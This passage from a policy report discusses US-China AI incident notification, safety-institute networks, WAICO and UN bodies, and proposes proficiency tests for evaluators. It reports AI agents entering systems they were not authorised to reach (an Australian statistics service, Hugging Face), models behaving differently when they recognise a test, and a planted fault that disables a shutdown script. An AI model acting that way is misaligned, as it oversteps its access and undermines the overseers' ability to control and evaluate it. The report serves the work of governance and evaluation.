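| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |

If the trigger for notification is damage to the other country, Washington would have had no reason to alert Beijing to two OpenAI incidents in 2026, because neither is known to have harmed China. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's individual records. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face.

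If the trigger is the model's behaviour, both might qualify, because the systems went where nobody had authorised them to go. 玉渊谭天 leans towards such a trigger, arguing that both countries need to know at once when a model escapes or goes out of control. Prompt notice would let the other country check its own models for the same fault before anything similar happened there. But it would also require a government to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure and indirectly reveal what its most advanced models can do. Washington and Beijing would probably accept a trigger based on damage first and could add the most serious escapes later.

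Companies usually learn of an incident before governments do, which makes it harder to determine who should send an alert. If an American company discovered at 2 a.m. that one of its AI agents had entered a Chinese port's computer system, engineers would have to work out what happened, lawyers would have to decide whether to tell the government, and an official would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report to Beijing. If each step took four hours, Beijing would receive the alert at 2 p.m., by which time the port's own staff might have found the agent and blamed American intelligence. Requiring companies to report such incidents to their government within an hour or two would improve the channel more than a faster line between the capitals would.

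Open-weight models make the question harder still. Bessent described alerts about an incident involving a country's own models. But if a gang in a third country used an altered copy of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to attack an American hospital, the Americans would find out first, and people in China might not know about it. A better rule would require whichever government detects a serious incident to tell the other, wherever the model came from.

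Even a well-designed alert system fails if the other side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing treated the call as a political matter and declined it as a way of expressing displeasure. The AI channel would be more reliable if it connected technical duty officers, whose conversations carry no diplomatic meaning, and if they had an agreed way to pass urgent messages up to their leaders.

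The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the message. A country that had launched a deliberate cyberattack might claim that a rogue agent was responsible. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent inside a power company's network, and at first think there is a 30% chance that it is an accident and a 70% chance that it is an attack. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents and a false alert, as cover, in 20% of attacks. These figures are invented, but they show how the channel would affect the officials' judgement:

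- If an alert arrives, the chance of an accident rises from 30% to about 66%.
- If no alert arrives, it falls to about 5%.
- If the officials thought Washington would send a false alert in 80% of attacks, a message would raise the chance only to about 33%, and the channel would be nearly useless.

The second result is the most worrying, since an alert may be missing only because the company has not told its government about the accident. If Washington in fact sent a timely alert after only 45% of accidents, the true chance that an incident without an alert was an accident would be about 23%, and the Chinese officials would be far too confident that they were under attack. Each government should therefore tell the other how much it can realistically detect, because a crisis could become worse if officials expect more from the channel than it can deliver.

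The two countries could easily fix some of this by each naming an office and exchanging a test message every month. They could also agree on a short form giving the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agent is still running and how to recognise its traffic. The recipient could then find and isolate the agent without learning how it had broken in.

玉渊谭天 argues for binding rules on what countries must report, by when and with what information, and for consequences if they do not comply. It reasons that governments need reports to build a record of cases, and need that record to learn how risks develop. The argument is sound, but penalties could discourage the reporting that the record depends on. A country facing a penalty for a late alert might send none and deny that it knew of the risk. A better first step would be to bar both sides from using the contents of an alert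 to justify sanctions, at least when the alert arrived on time.

### The American argument over the talks

American analysts disagree about whether the dialogue is worth pursuing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to keep robust commitments. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants to apply pressure through export controls instead. Matt Sheehan and others at the Carnegie Endowment favour talks but would not trade chips for promises about safety. The Asia Society worries that government agencies lack the capacity to carry out whatever the leaders agree.

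The Geneva talks support part of McGuire's case, because China's delegates came to discuss export controls. Chinese officials still raise the subject. Chen Yixin and TC260 both treat American technology controls as an AI security risk. Xi made the same complaint more elegantly in Washington, in his remark about not guarding against each other.

So far, though, the talks do not seem to have won China better chips. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier. Washington had reportedly approved H200 sales to some of them as early as May. Three summits and a round of talks on AI had not raised the limit, which is some evidence that Washington can discuss safety without making concessions on exports.

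It is less clear that pressure would make China more cooperative. McGuire's approach could work if falling well behind made China keener on shared limits. But China might instead decide that the limits were meant to keep it behind, which is how Chinese officials already describe American controls. Selling China the H200 may not give Washington much leverage either. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the chip because they were trying to build their own supply, although he thought they were probably many years behind.

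The Carnegie position avoids this problem by asking for talks that both countries would want whatever happens to chips, since neither gains from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the two subjects are hard to keep apart when the same people handle both. Since September, China has treated the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, where export controls are an obvious topic. A separate technical group with its own schedule would make the Carnegie approach easier to implement, but Beijing would have to agree not to use attendance as leverage.

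The division of work in Washington supports the Asia Society's argument. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, promised an exchange of testing practice that the Commerce Department would have to deliver, because CAISI belongs to it. Bessent has also differed publicly with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played down the disagreement after Shenzhen. In China, Vice-Premier He leads the talks, while the CAC controls compulsory testing and laboratories do most of the work on frontier risks. Each side would need an order from its top leaders to bring the right people into the talks.

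Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that federal cooperation might be slow but that his state could go first, building trust and a framework that others could later adopt. California cannot commit the United States to anything or answer an alert from Beijing on its behalf. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, so state rules on reporting incidents could give the federal government the information it would need to alert Beijing.

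The public record so far supports the Asia Society's worry better than McGuire's. The leaders have agreed to talk and to warn each other, and the missing details are mostly administrative, such as a date, a contact and a definition. Bad faith may still be part of the reason for the delay. But the published agreements contain little that Beijing could violate, and nothing that would let Washington detect a violation. A commitment to answer a monthly test message would reveal no secrets, and if one side stopped answering, the other would know within a day.

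## Summits, the United Nations and the networks of safety institutes

Chinese and American testers could also work together in a body with other member countries, where a third country might lead the exercise and neither side would seem to be conceding to the other. China already takes part in most of the forums where governments make statements about AI safety, but it is not a member of the main one where government institutes test models together.

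### China's record at the AI summits

Governments have held four large summits on civilian AI since 2023. China attended all of them but did not sign the texts from Seoul, which dealt most directly with testing.

| Summit | Main text | China | United States | Was testing part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the European Union) | Signed | Signed | In general terms |
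| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | Signed neither | Signed both | Yes, with work on shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (about 60 countries and organisations) | Signed | Declined | No |
| Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration (more than 80 countries) | Signed | Signed | Only through a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

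At Bletchley the governments agreed that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature". MIRI quotes this passage as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. The governments also said that the developers of the most powerful models have a particular responsibility to test them. The next day a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, met the leading companies and agreed that states should have a role in testing models before and after release.

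The gap widened in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union held the leaders' session without China and agreed that their safety institutes would cooperate. Chinese officials joined the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign its statement, in which the other governments agreed to work out when the risks of a frontier model become severe. Their examples included help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. China more likely objected to building on a leaders' declaration it had no part in writing than to the subject itself, since both examples resemble red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on in Beijing two months earlier. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, did sign the companies' commitments in Seoul and so agreed to set risk thresholds, a duty its government had not endorsed.

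In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. China signed, but this committed it to little, because the text required no tests and set no limits. In Delhi, the United States and China both signed the main declaration for the first time since Bletchley, but its commitments were voluntary and general.

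China also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a smaller agreement that dealt more directly with testing. Six countries and ten companies signed it in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States did not sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it is especially reluctant.

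Summits are poorly suited to testing because they last only a few days, the host changes each time and no permanent staff remain to maintain a set of test questions. But governments can use them to commission work, and both the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes started that way.

### The institutes' network

The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a first trial, before the exercise in ten languages, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta.

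In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name no longer suited all of them, since Britain's institute had replaced "safety" with "security" in its title and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name also describes a narrower purpose, improving the science of measuring what models do.

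That purpose should suit China better than the old one, because members can compare measurement methods without agreeing on what counts as safe. Chinese officials would not have to explain whether *anquan* includes political speech.

China is outside partly because of how the network began. Most of its members had signed the statement on cooperation between institutes in Seoul, and China had no institute when they first met. CnAISDA was launched in Paris three months later, but rivalry remains an obstacle. Institutes that test for cyberattacks and biological weapons hold methods that their governments would not want a competitor to see, and the American institute belongs to a department that also enforces export controls on China.

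### What a Chinese seat would require

The network has no treaty, so its members could admit China just by agreeing to. But the United States could probably prevent this by objecting or withdrawing its testers.

China would also have to decide whom to send. CnAISDA is a coalition that speaks for other institutions and does little testing itself. This is not so unusual, since the French institute also brings together existing state bodies and Singapore's is based at a university. It matters more whether the Chinese representative could commit anyone to run a test and publish the result. A CnAISDA delegation that included testers from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would have the necessary political backing and skills, but it would still need Beijing's permission to release unflattering results.

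Observer status would be easier, and the members could limit it to work that is already public. A Chinese institute could begin by repeating the ten-language exercise with the published prompts. If its results were close to the originals, the network could invite it to the sessions on grading and translation, where it would learn little that it could use against anyone, and keep the sessions on cyber and biological testing for members. Singapore tried a similar arrangement with the roles reversed in its January 2026 red-teaming challenge, in which Concordia AI competed and the French and South Korean institutes observed.

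However, Beijing might refuse a lesser status in the network. Cai Cuihong's insistence on reciprocity suggests that the two sides could exchange observers. The Council of China's new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) can grant observer status, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A member of the network could observe WAICO in Shanghai while a Chinese institute observed the network. Neither side would have to accept the other's rules, and each would see whether the other was doing any testing.

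### Where Chinese scientists already take part

Chinese experts have been involved in the International AI Safety Report since it began. The report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. The governments at the Bletchley summit asked for it, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominate experts to comment on the drafts. Yi Zeng was China's nominee on the original panel, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the senior advisers.

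The report does not involve testing models, so it cannot replace a joint evaluation, but it can make one easier to design. If Chinese and American experts have both accepted its summary of the evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, their institutes can start from that summary instead of arguing about whether the problem exists. The report could also list findings that rest on a single laboratory's work, and two institutes could then try to reproduce one.

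The Singapore Consensus has a similar use. More than a hundred researchers met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research. Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang helped plan the meeting with Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. The participants divided the field into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that competitors would want to share because an accident would harm them all. Joint evaluation fits this description, but the participants had no authority to fund it or to open a company's model to testers.

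The same few Chinese names appear in these projects and in the Beijing red lines. Foreign scientists therefore have partners they know, several of whom also lead CnAISDA. But the connection is fragile, because it depends on a handful of senior people staying interested and keeping their standing with the leadership. Younger Chinese testers, who would have to run a joint evaluation, have fewer foreign contacts.

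### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed China's own venue, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Concordia AI found the details and timetable vague at the time. Less than a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO is not part of the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes.

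*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the organization's founders, with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries signed the founding agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the organization had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. No major Western democracy joined at the launch, and India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

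The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November in its ratification decision (2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that China was the first country to ratify it. He also promised to press ahead with making the organisation operational, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). WAICO therefore had a treaty and members in November but was probably not yet doing regular work.

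Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) sets out three areas of work, and testing is not among them. WAICO will help developing countries build their AI skills and get access to the technology. It will match countries that have AI resources with those that need them, and encourage joint industrial and open-source projects. It will also support the UN's goals and its role in AI governance. Xinhua calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not put "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development.

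That assurance helps to attract members, but it is a poor basis for safety inspections. A government told that its model had failed a shutdown test could call almost any resulting demand unnecessary. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body for former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's other functions. That function offers the best opportunity for evaluation, because it could include a common standard for testing models if the Council wanted one.

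WAICO could test Chinese open-weight models in languages that the network has not tested. Many WAICO members will use these models in languages that foreign testers rarely cover. The network's exercise in ten languages did not include Lao, Kazakh or Urdu. If the Lao government wanted to put a Chinese model behind a public advice line, WAICO could pay Lao speakers to write 300 harmful and 100 harmless requests, run them on the model and publish how often it gave dangerous help or refused a harmless question. Other members could repeat the test in their own languages. The results would help protect people in Laos and give the developer information it is unlikely to have collected itself.

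One objection is that China hosts WAICO and Chinese companies would have made most of the models under test. At the conference where he announced WAICO, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to Graylin and colleagues. A government that benefits from such offers may hesitate to embarrass a Chinese company. WAICO could reduce this pressure if each member chose its own testers and published its results without the Secretariat's approval.

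Graylin and colleagues describe two views of WAICO. In the first, China is building a rival to the UN so that it can set standards and make other countries dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the second, WAICO will do much the same work as the UN's programmes for developing countries and could be combined with them. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO will do. He recommends taking observer status and doing technical work on evaluation standards rather than boycotting the organisation.

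This seems right, at least until WAICO has a record. Observers could then see whether its standards deal with safety or mainly promote Chinese products. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that the two aims are connected, because Beijing's bid to lead on governance would attract little support without models that people abroad want to use.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

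China also backs two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year. Their summaries may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to every UN member. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

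The following month, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, supported both and said that WAICO could complement them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* contrasts his remarks with a speech by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

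The American government objects to international control of AI, so it might still accept shared measurement. A UN panel that only summarises research does not control anyone. But the government would probably be suspicious of any UN body that began to test American models, and the panel would need consent from the government or the companies to get access to closed models.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin and colleagues report that participants and others had sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Most non-governmental groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building skills and computing power. Guterres proposed a global fund for AI. More than twenty countries had nominated centres for a UN-backed training network.

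Governments' priorities matter here because governments pay for UN programmes. A ministry with no computing centre has good reason to ask for one before it considers whether a frontier model can copy itself. This agenda could still benefit testing if the new centres get computing power and trained staff. Some of them could then repeat published tests of open-weight models, which would give small countries a way to check what Chinese and American institutes tell them.

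### The World Internet Conference proposal

The most detailed plan for putting the UN at the centre of frontier safety comes from an expert group at the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. Yi Zeng and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led work on the group's report, published in November 2025, and about forty Chinese and foreign experts contributed. According to Concordia AI, they complained that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety evaluations of frontier models.

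They want governments to agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and to restrict the use of AI in sensitive work on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Countries would share evaluation tools and testing platforms so they could warn each other early. In an emergency, agreed procedures would let them suspend dangerous experiments and stop a model's deployment.

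The shared platforms are the part most relevant to joint evaluation. A platform could hold test questions, the software to run them and a record of past results. A country without its own institute could use it to test an open-weight model. The emergency procedures would be much harder to agree on. Somebody would have to decide whether a test result justified stopping an experiment in another country, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give a UN official that power.

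A common scale for incidents would be a more modest start. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into four levels by the importance of the affected service, the business loss and the harm to society. The guidelines require companies to report significant incidents to regulators, but they barely address frontier risks. Other countries could compare this scale with their own before trying to write a rule about when to intervene.

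The proposal carries some weight because it is linked to the CAC, which also runs China's compulsory tests. But Concordia AI found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not discuss its safety. The plan should therefore count as a proposal by experts with access to the regulator, not as China's negotiating position.

### A closed club or a slow assembly

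China's case against small groups goes back to its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The Government of China resubmitted the initiative to a UN commission in *Contribution by China* (2025). China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* draws a sharper contrast between WAICO's open and inclusive approach and an American one that relies on export controls.

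There are good reasons to involve more countries in setting AI standards. An open-weight model can harm people in any country, no matter who tested it. A standard written by a few rich countries may not cover languages and dangers that matter elsewhere, and could keep foreign products out of those countries' markets. Countries that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to follow it. At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

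The exclusion is also real. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. China was not among the 118 because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its complaint about exclusion from testing is fair, but it has had far more say in AI governance than most of the countries it speaks for. WAICO is open to every state, but it does not fully resolve the complaint because the United States, where most of the strongest closed models are made, is not a member.

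The objection to universal bodies is that they are slow and seldom test anything. More than ten months passed between the UN resolution and the first Global Dialogue. If each of the UN's 193 members spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take more than nine and a half hours. That is most of the working time in a two-day meeting, and delegates could not write a test protocol that way. Requiring consensus can make matters worse. In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, one determined country can remove the substance from a text that most others support.

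Yet at least one nearly universal body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), does carry out tests. Its 193 member states include China and the United States. It inspects chemical plants and relies on a network of approved national laboratories to analyse samples. To win approval, a laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests, in which the OPCW sends the same prepared samples to many laboratories and checks whether each identifies the right chemicals.

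AI evaluators could borrow this method. A neutral organiser would take an open-weight model and train a hidden fault into it, such as a tendency to disable its shutdown script in 2% of relevant cases. It would send the altered model to institutes in several countries without saying what was wrong, then publish which of them had found the fault. An institute that ran 50 relevant scenarios would have a 36% chance of missing the fault, while one that ran 200 would have a less than 2% chance. The exercise would not require any company to reveal a secret model or any government to accept a rival's judgement about its own products. It would test the evaluators' competence and honesty, which are among the main things that Americans and Chinese doubt about each other.

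A laboratory that did well in such an exercise could still hide bad results about a real model from its own country, but governments would know that it was able to find them. The OPCW has no mandate to test AI models in general, but it might be willing to help with the chemical part, since it recently co-hosted a workshop with China on AI and chemical safety. Concordia AI found the workshop mentioned in China's arms control white paper of November 2025.

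Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai expressed unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), perhaps with a link to the UN. A standard is more realistic than an inspectorate. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but a model's weights can be copied in minutes without removing the original. A standard could specify how to run a test and what to report, and countries could then recognise each other's results, as they already do for many industrial products.

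### Comparing the venues

Joint evaluation needs a venue that includes both China and the United States, has people who know how to test AI systems, and has its members' permission to test them. The table compares the main candidates as of early December 2026.

| Venue | Membership | Technical capacity | Mandate to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Broad, with China and the United States | No permanent staff | None, though governments can commission work |
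| Network of institutes | Ten founding members, without China | High | Yes, for voluntary joint exercises |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts from about thirty countries, with Chinese participation | High for reviewing evidence | None |
| Singapore Consensus | More than a hundred researchers, including Chinese | High, but through their own institutions | None |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, without the United States | Little so far, though Chinese laboratories could help | Not among its announced tasks |
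| UN scientific panel | Forty experts appointed by the General Assembly | High for reviewing evidence | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Very little | None |
| World Internet Conference | Chinese-run forum with foreign experts | Through participants' institutions | None, but its experts propose shared platforms |

Only the network of safety institutes has both the skills and the mandate for joint evaluation, but China is not a member. Admitting China would require a political decision by the US government, which looks unlikely while the two governments are still arguing about chips. Giving a UN body the mandate would take longer, and most of that body's members would rather spend the money on something else.

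Singapore, which belongs to the network and has already worked with Chinese evaluators, can avoid both problems by running its own exercise. It could invite CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory to a proficiency test on an altered open-weight model, and include the British and Japanese institutes so that the test does not become a contest between two countries. The organisers could send the results to the UN panel and WAICO so that countries without an institute can see them. Switzerland, which is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, could set the participants a deadline.
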